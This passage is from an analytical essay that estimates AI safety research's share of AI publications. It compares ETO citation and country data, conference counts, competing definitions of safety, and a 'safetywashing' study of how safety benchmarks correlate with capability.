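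But companies keep other AI research private too. Semafor reported that big technology companies had published fewer papers since ChatGPT came out and were keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. The effect on safety's share depends on which kind of work they withhold more. Suppose safety makes up 4% of all AI research, published and unpublished:

| Safety research published | Other AI research published | Safety's share of published research |
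|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 4.0% |
| A quarter | Half | 2.0% |
| Half | A quarter | 7.7% |

Outsiders can't measure these publication rates, so they can't tell which row is closest to the truth. But if safety work made up 10% of AI research and only 2% of publications, researchers would have to be publishing other AI work at more than five times the rate of safety work. A gap that large is hard to believe for the whole field, which includes universities, where careers depend on publishing.

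Secrecy could also create a false trend. If companies stopped publishing most of their other research after 2023 but kept publishing on safety, safety's share of conference papers would rise without any new safety work. But to explain the whole rise from 1.5% to 8.3%, companies would have had to hold back more than 50,000 papers that ICLR and ICML would otherwise have accepted in 2026, when the two conferences accepted about 12,000.

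### Whether the number matters more than the share

A small share of a huge literature can still be a lot of research. Semafor made this point about ETO's count of 30,000 safety articles while setting out the case for effective accelerationism, a movement that thinks worrying about AI's risks does more harm than good. It called the number significant for such a young technology and asked how many papers on car safety people had written before the Model T.

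The comparison with cars is weak because it leaves out the total number of papers about cars. If engineers wrote few papers about cars of any kind before 1908, a small number of papers on car safety wouldn't show how much attention safety got.

A better argument is that every developer can use the same safety result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique, and any number of companies can use the published method at once. If AI research doubled while safety research stayed the same size, safety's share would roughly halve, but developers would have just as many safety results to use.

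The reply is that new systems bring new safety problems. Delaney and colleagues explain that people find it harder to judge a model's answers as its abilities grow, so human feedback may work on today's systems but fail on later ones. Researchers are therefore trying alternatives, such as having two models criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. New ways of using a model can also create problems. For example, the safeguards a developer builds into its own chatbot may be missing when another company builds a product on the same model.

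Both sides have a point, because AI papers differ in how many new safety problems they create. A paper that uses an existing vision model to spot crop disease probably creates very few, while a paper on a new way to train autonomous agents could create many. A falling share is more worrying if the growth is in papers like the second, but neither the share nor the number of safety papers shows which kind is growing.

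Some critics doubt that any number of papers would be enough. In a *Scientific American* article cited by Semafor, Tamlyn Hunt argued that researchers can't hope to control an AI far more intelligent than people and that the only safe course is to pause development.

### Weighting papers by citations

Counting papers gives a forgotten article the same weight as a famous one. Citations offer a rough correction, and they favour safety. In ETO's first edition, the average safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16. In the second, the figures were 28 and 16. Safety's share of all citations to AI articles follows from these averages:

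**share of citations = share of articles × (citations per safety article / citations per AI article)**

| Years covered | Share of articles | Ratio of average citations | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 2% | 33/16 = 2.06 | 4.1% |
| 2018–2023 | 2% | 28/16 = 1.75 | 3.5% |

If calculated from ETO's counts of 30,000 safety articles and 1.2 million AI articles instead of its rounded 2%, the first result would be 5.2%. Weighting by citations therefore roughly doubles safety's share, but at least 94% of citations still go to other AI research.

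Average citation counts can mislead because a small share of articles receives most of the citations. ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024 list 11,829 safety articles with an American author, averaging 48.1 citations each. The 1,643 of these that rank in the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide for their year average 235.3, so about 14% of the American articles received about 68% of the citations. Averages also vary widely by country and employer. Safety articles by Indian authors average 13 citations, while those by Microsoft researchers average 99.7.

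Average citations also depend on age, because older articles have had longer to collect them. Safety articles are probably younger than AI articles in general, since their number has grown faster, and that would bias the comparison against safety. The many new safety articles in 2023 may explain part of the fall from 33 to 28. But fast growth can also raise the average, since every new safety article is likely to cite earlier ones.

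Even a perfect citation count would measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it makes AI safer. For example, researchers often cite a defence because they have found a way to break it.

### Who is behind the papers

The conference count gives equal weight to a paper from a dedicated safety group and one from a university lab with no earlier interest in safety. To find out who was behind the papers, the researchers searched each one's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or only a passing mention.

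In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had one, or 16%. The number of papers without a known connection therefore rose from four to 804.

Nine papers are too few to be a reliable starting point, but the later figures also suggest a decline. Over all eight years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection. If the researchers applied the same rule throughout, about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had one, twice the proportion in 2026. Missed connections don't explain the drop. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of organisations' affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

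Many of the connections involve a few institutions. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, led more of the papers (48) than any other organisation. Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers and the next, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

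One reading is that safety has become a normal part of machine learning. Researchers now work on it without a specialist employer or grant, which is what people trying to build up a neglected field would hope for. The other reading is that the number of papers described as safety work has grown faster than the work itself. Researchers who would once have described a paper as being about reliability or better training may now describe it as being about safety, because the subject is popular with reviewers and funders. The count doesn't rely on authors' own labels, but this change could still affect it, because the language model reads only titles and abstracts, where authors choose how to describe their work.

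Both are probably true to some degree. Papers with a known connection to dedicated safety groups are a stricter test, because other researchers can't add to their number by relabeling their own work. These papers rose from 0.2% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.3% in 2026, nearly a sevenfold increase. The 2019 figure is based on only five papers, so the size of the increase is very uncertain, but the dedicated groups' output does seem to have grown faster than the conferences.

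The researchers don't treat the number of papers as a measure of progress. They suggest that efforts to help the field should aim for better and more relevant research, not only more papers and researchers. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

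### Papers written with language models

Language models have made papers quicker to write, so a paper may represent less work in 2026 than it did in 2019. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) looked for signs of machine-assisted writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, then compared authors who had started using language models with similar authors who hadn't. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv and by 60% on SSRN, a social science repository, relative to the other authors. The study left out the core areas of AI to avoid mistaking the boom in AI research for an effect of the tools.

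They don't claim to have proved that language models caused the increase. They dated each author's adoption from the first paper that their software flagged, a method critics have questioned. An author who posts several papers in a month has more chances to be flagged, so the recorded date will tend to fall in a productive spell. Contaldi (2026) reports that the critics' test with made-up adoption dates also produced an apparent gain. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this problem and, as its title indicates, still finds a link. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) matched mainly biomedical authors by field, career stage and earlier output. They also found a link, as authors whose papers showed more signs of AI writing became more productive after 2022.

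A general rise in output would not change safety's share of AI papers. The tools would change it only if they raised safety researchers' output by a larger or smaller percentage than other AI researchers' output.

Researchers in different areas of AI may well use language models to different degrees when writing papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran detection software on computer science abstracts from arXiv. It flagged 20.2% of those in the Computers and Society category as machine-written, compared with 9.9% in machine learning and 7.0% in computer vision. None of these categories corresponds to AI safety, though Computers and Society includes many papers on the social effects of AI. The results for abstracts also overstate how many papers a machine wrote in full. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the software on the full text of the flagged papers, it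 flagged only 58% of them again.

Unequal use would have to be extreme to explain the rise at the conferences. If safety researchers had written 36% more papers since 2023 and everyone else's output had stayed the same, safety's share would have risen from 1.5% to 2.0%. To reach 8.3% this way, safety researchers would have had to increase their output almost sixfold.

The figure of 36% comes from papers posted before mid-2024, and newer tools can do much more than edit text. Contaldi had an AI agent collect the data, run the analysis and draft the paper in under four hours, and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. Contaldi also finds a sharp upward break in arXiv's growth in early 2026, after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods. Submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their earlier trend, and in mathematics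 they more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026.

AI research shows no such break, so there is no sign yet that agents have suddenly inflated the number of AI papers. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew by about 43% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 41% a year earlier. However, AI researchers may have adopted the tools sooner, and a modest effect could be hard to see in a category that was already growing so fast.

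The surge in papers has also led arXiv to change its rules, which could move safety's share in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, arXiv has not accepted review and position papers in computer science unless they have already been published elsewhere. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that such papers make up 49% of Computers and Society but only 2% of computer vision. If safety researchers write more of them than other AI researchers do, the rule will lower safety's share of arXiv even if they do as much research as before.

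## Whether safety grew faster than AI research in the ETO data

Based on ETO's growth rates, safety's share of AI articles nearly doubled from 2017 to 2022. The increase is easy to miss because ETO gave the share as about 2% in both 2024 and 2025.

### The change from 2017 to 2022

With growth of 121% for AI articles and 315% for safety articles, the yearly counts ended at 2.21 and 4.15 times their starting size. Safety's share therefore rose by a factor of

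**4.15 / 2.21 = 1.88**

Rounding in ETO's percentages hardly affects this result. It also doesn't depend on the exact number of articles, so it holds whether the AI total was 1.2 million or slightly more.

The growth rates show how much the share changed, but not where it started or ended. Estimating that takes ETO's six-year totals and an assumption about the years in between. The simplest assumption is smooth growth, meaning that each count rose by the same percentage every year:

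1. There are five yearly steps from 2017 to 2022. Safety articles multiply by the fifth root of 4.15, or 1.329, at each step, and AI articles by the fifth root of 2.21, or 1.172.
2. Adding up the six years gives 13.7 times the 2017 count for safety (1 + 1.329 + 1.329² and so on) and 9.25 times the 2017 count for AI.
3. Dividing the totals by these numbers gives the 2017 counts: 30,000 / 13.7 is about 2,200 safety articles, and 1.2 million / 9.25 is about 130,000 AI articles. The share is 1.7%.
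4. Multiplying by 4.15 and 2.21 gives about 9,100 safety articles and 287,000 AI articles in 2022. The share is 3.2%.

| Year | Safety articles (estimate) | AI articles (estimate) | Safety share (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |

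By this estimate, the pooled share of 2.5% matches the share in 2020, so it was already out of date when ETO published its figures in 2024.

Different assumptions change the estimated shares slightly. If both counts rose in a straight line, the share went from 1.6% to 2.9%. DailyAI's article on ETO's findings gives around 1,800 safety articles a year at the start and over 7,000 at the end. With the AI estimates above, those figures give a rise from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The share in 2022 could therefore have been about 2.6% to 3.2%, but in each case it had nearly doubled.

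For the second edition, ETO's post says that safety research grew 312% from 2018 to 2023 but gives no matching rate for AI research as a whole. Safety's share could have stayed flat only if AI research had also quadrupled in those five years. AI research little more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, so a flat share is very unlikely.

### What the August 2026 update implies

ETO's *Research Almanac* dashboard now has newer data, updated on 11 August 2026 and covering 2019 to 2024. For each topic, a table lists the ten countries with the most articles, with each country's article count and percentage of the world total. ETO includes articles with no recorded country in its overall totals, so dividing a country's count by its percentage should give the number of articles worldwide.

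For example, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and puts them at 21% of the total. That 21% could be anything from 20.5% to 21.5% before rounding, so the total is between 55,000 and 57,700. Other countries narrow the range, because one world total has to fit all of them. The most useful rows for safety, and for all AI articles, are these:

| Country and topic | Articles, 2019–2024 | Stated share of world total | Implied world total |
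|---|---|---|---|
| United States, safety | 11,829 | 21% | 55,000 to 57,700 |
| China, safety | 6,772 | 12% | 54,200 to 58,900 |
| Germany, safety | 2,588 | 5% | 47,100 to 57,500 |
| China, all AI | 459,932 | 25% | 1.80 to 1.88 million |
| United States, all AI | 261,681 | 14% | 1.80 to 1.94 million |
| India, all AI | 186,797 | 10% | 1.78 to 1.97 million |

The totals that fit every row are 55,000 to 57,500 safety articles and 1.80 to 1.88 million AI articles. Safety's share is therefore between 2.9% and 3.2%.

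ETO's separate tables for the most-cited tenth of articles can be used to check safety's share of AI research. The United States has 1,643 of the highly cited safety articles, or 30%, and China has 916, or 16%. These figures are consistent only with a total of about 5,560 highly cited safety articles, which implies about 55,600 safety articles overall. The same method gives 1.78 to 1.82 million AI articles, so safety's share is about 3.1%.

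The pooled share rose from 2.5% for 2017–2022 to about 3% for 2019–2024, even though the two periods overlap by four years. If safety and AI research had both kept growing at the smooth rates estimated above, the share for 2019–2024 would have been similar, at 3.2%, with about 53,000 safety articles out of 1.65 million AI articles. ETO found somewhat more articles of both kinds.

The new totals also help explain the second edition's puzzling figures, which imply about 2.25 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023. The newer tables show fewer than 1.9 million for a period one year later, when the field was larger. Unless ETO has since removed a great many AI articles, the share for 2018–2023 was probably between 2.5% and 3% rather than "about 2%".

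### Growth and share by country

The new tables also give growth from 2019 to 2024 for each country. Nine countries appear in both the safety table and the AI table, and safety grew faster than AI research in all nine.

| Country | Growth of AI articles | Growth of safety articles | Rise in safety share | Safety share, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 66% | 1.2-fold | 4.5% |
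| Germany | 43% | 139% | 1.7-fold | 3.9% |
| Canada | 43% | 137% | 1.7-fold | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 48% | 119% | 1.5-fold | 3.2% |
| France | 11% | 109% | 1.9-fold | 2.9% |
| Italy | 70% | 176% | 1.6-fold | 2.5% |
| Japan | 14% | 130% | 2.0-fold | 1.6% |
| China | 119% | 365% | 2.1-fold | 1.5% |
| India | 212% | 1,481% | 5.1-fold | 1.2% |

India's growth of 1,481% is so high mainly because the country started with few safety articles. If growth was smooth, India would have published about 65 in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024. The American figures are more informative. The United States started with the highest share and had the smallest relative gain, but its safety articles still grew by almost twice the percentage that its AI articles did.

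The worldwide share rises more slowly than might be expected from these figures, because AI research has grown fastest in countries where safety's share is low. Safety's share in the United States is three times China's, but US AI output grew by only 35% while China's more than doubled and India's tripled. Countries with low shares produce a larger part of the world's AI research each year, which pulls the average down even though every country's own share is rising.

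Assuming smooth growth again, the effect in the three largest producers of AI research looks like this:

| Country | AI articles in 2019 | AI articles in 2024 | Safety share in 2019 | Safety share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37,000 | 50,000 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| China | 50,000 | 109,000 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| India | 16,000 | 51,000 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| All three | 104,000 | 211,000 | 2.0% | 2.7% |

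The American share of these AI articles fell from 36% to 24%. If each country had kept its 2019 share of the total, the combined safety share would have reached 3.0% in 2024 instead of 2.7%. The shift towards China and India therefore cancelled about a third of the gain. These figures are rough because an article with authors in two countries counts once for each.

By the same estimate, safety articles from all nine countries combined grew by about 163% and AI articles by about 83%, so safety's share of their AI articles rose 1.4-fold. If the rest of the world followed the same pattern, safety's worldwide share rose from about 2.5% in 2019 to 3.5% in 2024.

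Research on large language models grew faster than safety research. ETO says the number of articles on large language models grew by 886%, and it counts more than 130,000 of them from 2019 to 2024, over twice as many as on safety. The number of articles on AI in medicine grew by 213%.

### Revisions to the data

Comparing one ETO edition with another can mislead, as the American figures show. In the first edition, American authors contributed to about 12,000 safety articles and 216,000 AI articles (18% of all AI articles), which gives safety a 5.6% share of American AI research. The tables for 2019–2024 give 4.5%. Comparing the two suggests that safety's share fell by a fifth, but the growth rates in the newer tables show that it rose.

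ETO's count of American safety articles fell from about 13,500 in the second edition to 11,829 in the latest. Moving the six-year period forward should raise the count when output is growing, so ETO almost certainly changed the underlying records.

In 2025, ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* described new software ETO had built to match authors to organisations and countries. The software added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. These changes should affect the worldwide totals much less, because an article stays in the total whichever country it belongs to.

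ETO also dropped the commercial database Web of Science, which removed roughly 7% of the publications in its corpus. It found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, and an even loss leaves the share unchanged. Even if AI research lost 7% of its articles and none of them were about safety, a share of 2.5% would rise only to 2.7%, so dropping the database can't account for the whole increase to 3%.

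The growth rates are more reliable evidence than a comparison of editions, since each pair of rates comes from a single version of the data. However, the way ETO identifies safety articles may skew them. To train its classifier, ETO wrote rules for labelling articles automatically, and some used the year of publication. If those rules made the classifier more likely to label a recent article as safety than an older one with similar content, ETO's figures would exaggerate safety's growth. ETO doesn't say how much the year affected the results.

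### Articles that arrive late

Catalogues take time to add new publications, and ETO warns that the most recent two years of its data may be materially incomplete, a rule it calls rough and conservative. For the August 2026 update, the warning covers data from August 2024 onward, which includes the last months of the newest period. For the first edition, published in April 2024, it covered most of 2022. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a downloadable dataset, marks whether ETO considers each year's article counts materially complete.

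Missing articles make growth look too slow. If a fifth of the American articles from 2024 were still missing, the true growth from 2019 would be about 108% for safety instead of 66%, and about 69% for AI instead of 35%. Safety's share would be the same, because a fifth would be missing from both counts. The share goes wrong only when the catalogues pick up safety articles sooner or later than other AI articles:

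**measured share = true share × (fraction of safety articles indexed / fraction of AI articles indexed)**

If the true share were 3% and the database had 90% of safety articles but only 70% of AI articles, the measured share would be 3.9%. If those percentages were reversed, it would be 2.3%.

ETO says that some sources and types of data take longer to add than others. If safety researchers rely more on arXiv than other AI researchers do, and arXiv papers reach the corpus before journal articles, safety's latest share will be too high. ETO hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

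Uneven delays could explain some of the rise from 2017 to 2022, but hardly all of it. If the share had really been flat and ETO already had every safety article from 2022, ETO would have been missing 47% of that year's AI articles, and the true number would have been about 540,000 instead of 287,000. Even if AI output then stopped growing, there would be 1.6 million articles from 2022 to 2024. Adding the estimates for 2019 to 2021 brings the total to about 2.25 million, or 2.1 million after a 7% loss from removing Web of Science. ETO's newest tables allow for at most 1.88 million.

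Delays may matter more for the period since 2019. The number of safety articles grew by an estimated 163% in the nine countries, about half the 312% that ETO reported worldwide for 2018 to 2023, even though the conference count rose most sharply in 2024. Missing articles from late 2024 could explain part of the difference, as could articles with no recorded country, which can't count towards any country's growth rate. At least 44% of the safety articles in the newest data have no recorded author from any of the nine countries, compared with about a third of all AI articles. Some of these safety articles come from other countries, but if many are recent articles whose affiliations the catalogues haven't recorded, the country tables understate how fast safety research has grown.

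## What counts as a safety paper

ETO counts a paper as safety research if it helps AI systems work as intended in the real world without causing harm. The conference count includes only work on advanced AI and misalignment. ETO therefore classifies a study of racial bias in credit scoring as a safety paper, while the conference researchers classify it as an ethics paper.

### The two definitions

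ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". A system can do well in the laboratory and then fail in use because real data differ from its training data or because someone feeds it malicious inputs. Safety has to be the paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an unrelated article isn't enough.

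When a system's makers haven't said what they intended, ETO assumes they didn't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Designers presumably don't intend a self-driving car to kill people or a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally by race, so both outcomes count as safety failures. But the harm has to follow directly from what the system does, so an article on whether widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not count.

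Besides robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, ETO includes monitoring and control, tests of deployed systems, training for users and developers, and research on AI that can coordinate with people. It leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, research agendas, surveys of AI researchers, and the use of AI against problems such as crime or hacking. ETO's annotators are supposed to leave out any article whose subject is unclear.

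The conference researchers' language model assigns each paper to either safety or one of the three other classes, so a paper on whether preference training treats social groups fairly could fit both safety and ethics but can count as only one. The researchers acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They also score each safety paper on how centrally it addresses safety, but borderline and central papers count equally towards the 8.3%.

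### Seven hard cases

The table below applies the two written definitions to seven kinds of paper. Either project's software could label a particular paper differently.

| Paper about | ETO | Conference count |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Safety | Unclear: safety or reliability |
| Preference training that makes a chatbot more helpful | Unclear | Unclear: safety or general capabilities |
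| Mechanistic interpretability | Safety | Safety |
| A benchmark for hallucinations | Probably safety | Truthfulness |
| Bias in credit scoring | Safety | Ethics and fairness |
| Self-driving perception in rain | Probably safety | Reliability or general capabilities |
| Policy for frontier AI | Probably not safety | Safety |

ETO explicitly counts papers on adversarial examples as safety papers. The conference researchers have a safety subfield for adversarial robustness but also a separate class for reliability, and an attack on an image classifier could fit either. They probably put most such papers under reliability, since they found very few safety papers in the years when adversarial examples were already a large subject.

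Preference training is hard to classify because the same method can make a chatbot safer and more useful. ETO includes alignment with human intentions but excludes general improvements in accuracy, and it is wary of papers whose main evidence is benchmark gains. The conference researchers have a safety subfield for alignment training, but they rely on the language model to separate it from work that only makes chatbots more capable. Other lists of safety topics include the method without qualification. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts reinforcement learning from human feedback under teaching human-aligned objectives. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new safety papers, makes it one of ten main areas.

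Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations a neural network performs. It counts as safety under both definitions, but the conference researchers separate it from explainability, which they group with reliability. A method that finds a concept inside a language model is likely to count, while one that highlights the pixels behind an image classifier's decision probably doesn't.

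A benchmark for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, seems to fit ETO's definition because a model that invents facts isn't working properly. However, ETO's list of topics mentions tests only "in deployment environments". Rain causes a similar problem for self-driving cars by corrupting their camera images. A paper about that problem fits the definition, but one that proposes a more accurate detector and happens to test it in rain probably doesn't.

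The conference researchers' definition is narrower than ETO's except on policy. ETO generally excludes policy research because it thinks most of it aims to change people's incentives, not to show how to build or deploy safer systems, though it does include some governance measures. The conference researchers have a safety subfield for policy and governance, but its 26 papers from eight years hardly affect the share.

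### How much of the gap the definitions explain

ETO's share starts higher because researchers were already writing many papers on robustness, explainability and bias before 2019. It rises more slowly because these subjects make up most of the total, so even rapid growth in work on advanced AI adds little.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, collected 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers up to November 2023 and labelled each with the risks it addressed. The labels give a rough idea of how much of the older literature addressed each risk. Some papers had more than one label, so there are 475 labels in all.

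| Risk | Labels | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring, including poor understanding of how a system works | 72 | 15.2% |
| Badly specified systems | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control, including goals that conflict with people's preferences | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% |
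| Changing conditions | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour, including systems that modify themselves | 20 | 4.2% |

A narrow definition would include most of the papers on lack of control and undesirable behaviour, which account for 16% of the labels. A broader one might also include papers on monitoring and adversarial attacks, bringing the total to 42%. If ETO's safety articles had the same mix, its 2.5% share for 2017 to 2022 would fall to between 0.4% and 1.0%. The share in the conference count is 0.3% to 1.0% for 2019 to 2022, so the difference in definitions could explain all of the early gap.

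Different definitions can also explain much of the difference in growth. Suppose that in 2019, 0.4% of AI articles met a narrow definition and another 2.1% met only ETO's broader one, adding up to the estimated 2.5% for that year. If the second group stayed at 2.1%, the rise to an estimated 3.5% in 2024 would have come entirely from the first group, which would have grown from 0.4% to 1.4%. The narrow share would then have risen 3.5-fold and the broad share only 1.4-fold. Stanford HAI's share for responsible AI, a broader category measured at much the same conferences, stayed flat, which fits this explanation.

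The definitions can't explain everything. In 2024 the conferences' narrow share was 4.2%, higher than the 3.5% estimated for ETO's broad share. Narrowing a definition lowers the share, and the policy papers that the narrow definition adds are far too few to make up the difference. The conference share also grew faster, rising about 12-fold from 2019 to 2024, compared with 3.5-fold in the example. The 2019 baseline is unreliable because it counts only nine conference papers, but even from 2020 the share rose almost sixfold.

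The 3.5-fold rise may be too high, because the older subjects may also have gained share. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the yearly number of labels for all eight risks grew from 10 in 2017 to 104 in 2022. The numbers are small, but work on the older subjects seems to have grown too. If those subjects produced some of the increase in ETO's share, work on advanced AI produced less of it, and the mismatch with the conferences is larger.

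The rest of the gap must come from differences in venue or from classification errors. About half of the conferences' rise also came after 2024, when ETO's latest data end, so ETO's data can't yet be compared with that part. A better test for the earlier years would be to use the conference researchers' published labels to combine the safety, reliability and ethics classes, and see how this broader share changed at the same conferences.

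### The case for a broad definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote their review to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They think this idea shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt AI could cause a catastrophe. They see AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering, such as the work that made aircraft and medicines safer. They also note that some problems, such as making systems resistant to attack, matter for both current and future AI.

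Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a lot of published work fits a broad definition, but it can't show how large the narrow part is. They searched for papers containing words that start with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were likely to find many papers on robustness. They also required each paper to give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, which removed papers that were only about better performance. Even so, some papers in the largest group deal with low classification accuracy, which ETO would often treat as ordinary AI research. The review also leaves out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

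An even broader definition counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety research. This would cover research on bias in credit scoring and probably much of the privacy work that ETO leaves out. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

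Part of the dispute is whether AI ethics belongs inside AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the two as largely parallel tracks of alignment research, with safety dealing with very capable or deceptive systems and existential risk, and ethics with present harms and social bias.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the specialist conferences AIES and FAccT. The safety papers came from the earlier review and from a list of laboratories and researchers known for safety work. One author read every title and abstract and assigned up to three risks and three remedies to each paper.

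Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, and safety papers with badly specified systems. Many ethics papers but almost no safety papers used methods that involve the people affected by a system, and only safety papers studied how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Both groups worked on interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, governance, malicious use and changes in data. Their wording has also become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This may reflect shared interests, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools could be making all papers sound alike.

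This overlap makes it harder to defend a count that puts each paper in one class. If more papers fit either safety or ethics, small changes in wording will decide more of the labels, and the safety share could change without any change in the research.

### The case for a narrow definition

People who worry about catastrophe want to know how much research might prevent one, which a broad count doesn't measure. If researchers published another thousand papers on bias in credit scoring, ETO's safety share would rise, but the world might be no better prepared for an AI system that escapes human control.

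The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is much narrower. It covers research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and on which kinds of research could make that less likely. But it also includes work that sets out technical problems for others to solve, which ETO would often exclude as a research agenda, so neither definition fits entirely inside the other.

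Even under a narrow definition, people can disagree about which research helps. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answered the forum question *What are good alignment conference papers?* by listing several of his own papers, including one that tests image classifiers on corrupted pictures. Many people would call that ordinary robustness research, but *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts by Hendrycks and a co-author, presents robustness as one way to reduce existential risk.

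A paper's abstract may not reveal its purpose. Hendrycks wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with three other researchers for an academic audience. In a later work, he and a co-author say that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A classifier that looks for concern about advanced AI could miss papers like this. If researchers have become more willing to mention such concerns since 2023, part of the rise at the conferences could be kinds of safety work that already existed but that the classifier would have missed.

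In a discussion of *Defining alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, participants disagreed about whether the purpose of a paper should matter. One argued that it would be odd if someone could read all the interpretability work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. The opposing view was that a person who studies neural networks purely out of curiosity is doing basic science, even if the results help alignment.

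Judging papers by content is more practical for a count, because a classifier can't determine why a paper was written. But a count based on stated motives could be much higher. In the 2024 post *You should go to ML conferences*, one attendee judged about a third of ICML's best papers to be relevant to safety or alignment and said that safety concerns were part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. The count for that year is 370 papers across all three conferences, or 4.2%.

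### Capability research presented as safety research

A developer can make a model more capable and then advertise the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with common safety benchmarks.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks for skills such as mathematics and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always does better on safety, and a negative correlation means that more capable models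 tend to do worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions, used in research on oversight | 0.78 |
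| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By that standard, the first five rows are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work towards goals that can be measured separately from general capability. Their results don't fully support either the broad or the narrow definition. Several bias benchmarks, which a narrow definition leaves out, meet their criterion, while preference training and oversight, which it includes, do poorly.

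A high correlation doesn't prove that a line of research is useless for safety, because it compares different models and can't show whether a method makes any one of them safer. Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The score can fairly compare two methods on one model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy. The results on oversight are also weaker evidence against that research than they seem. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY because the questions are hard, so more capable models will do better on them whether or not an oversight method works.

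Later studies suggest that a benchmark's link with capability can vary. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the models' ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. The official score is also weak because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

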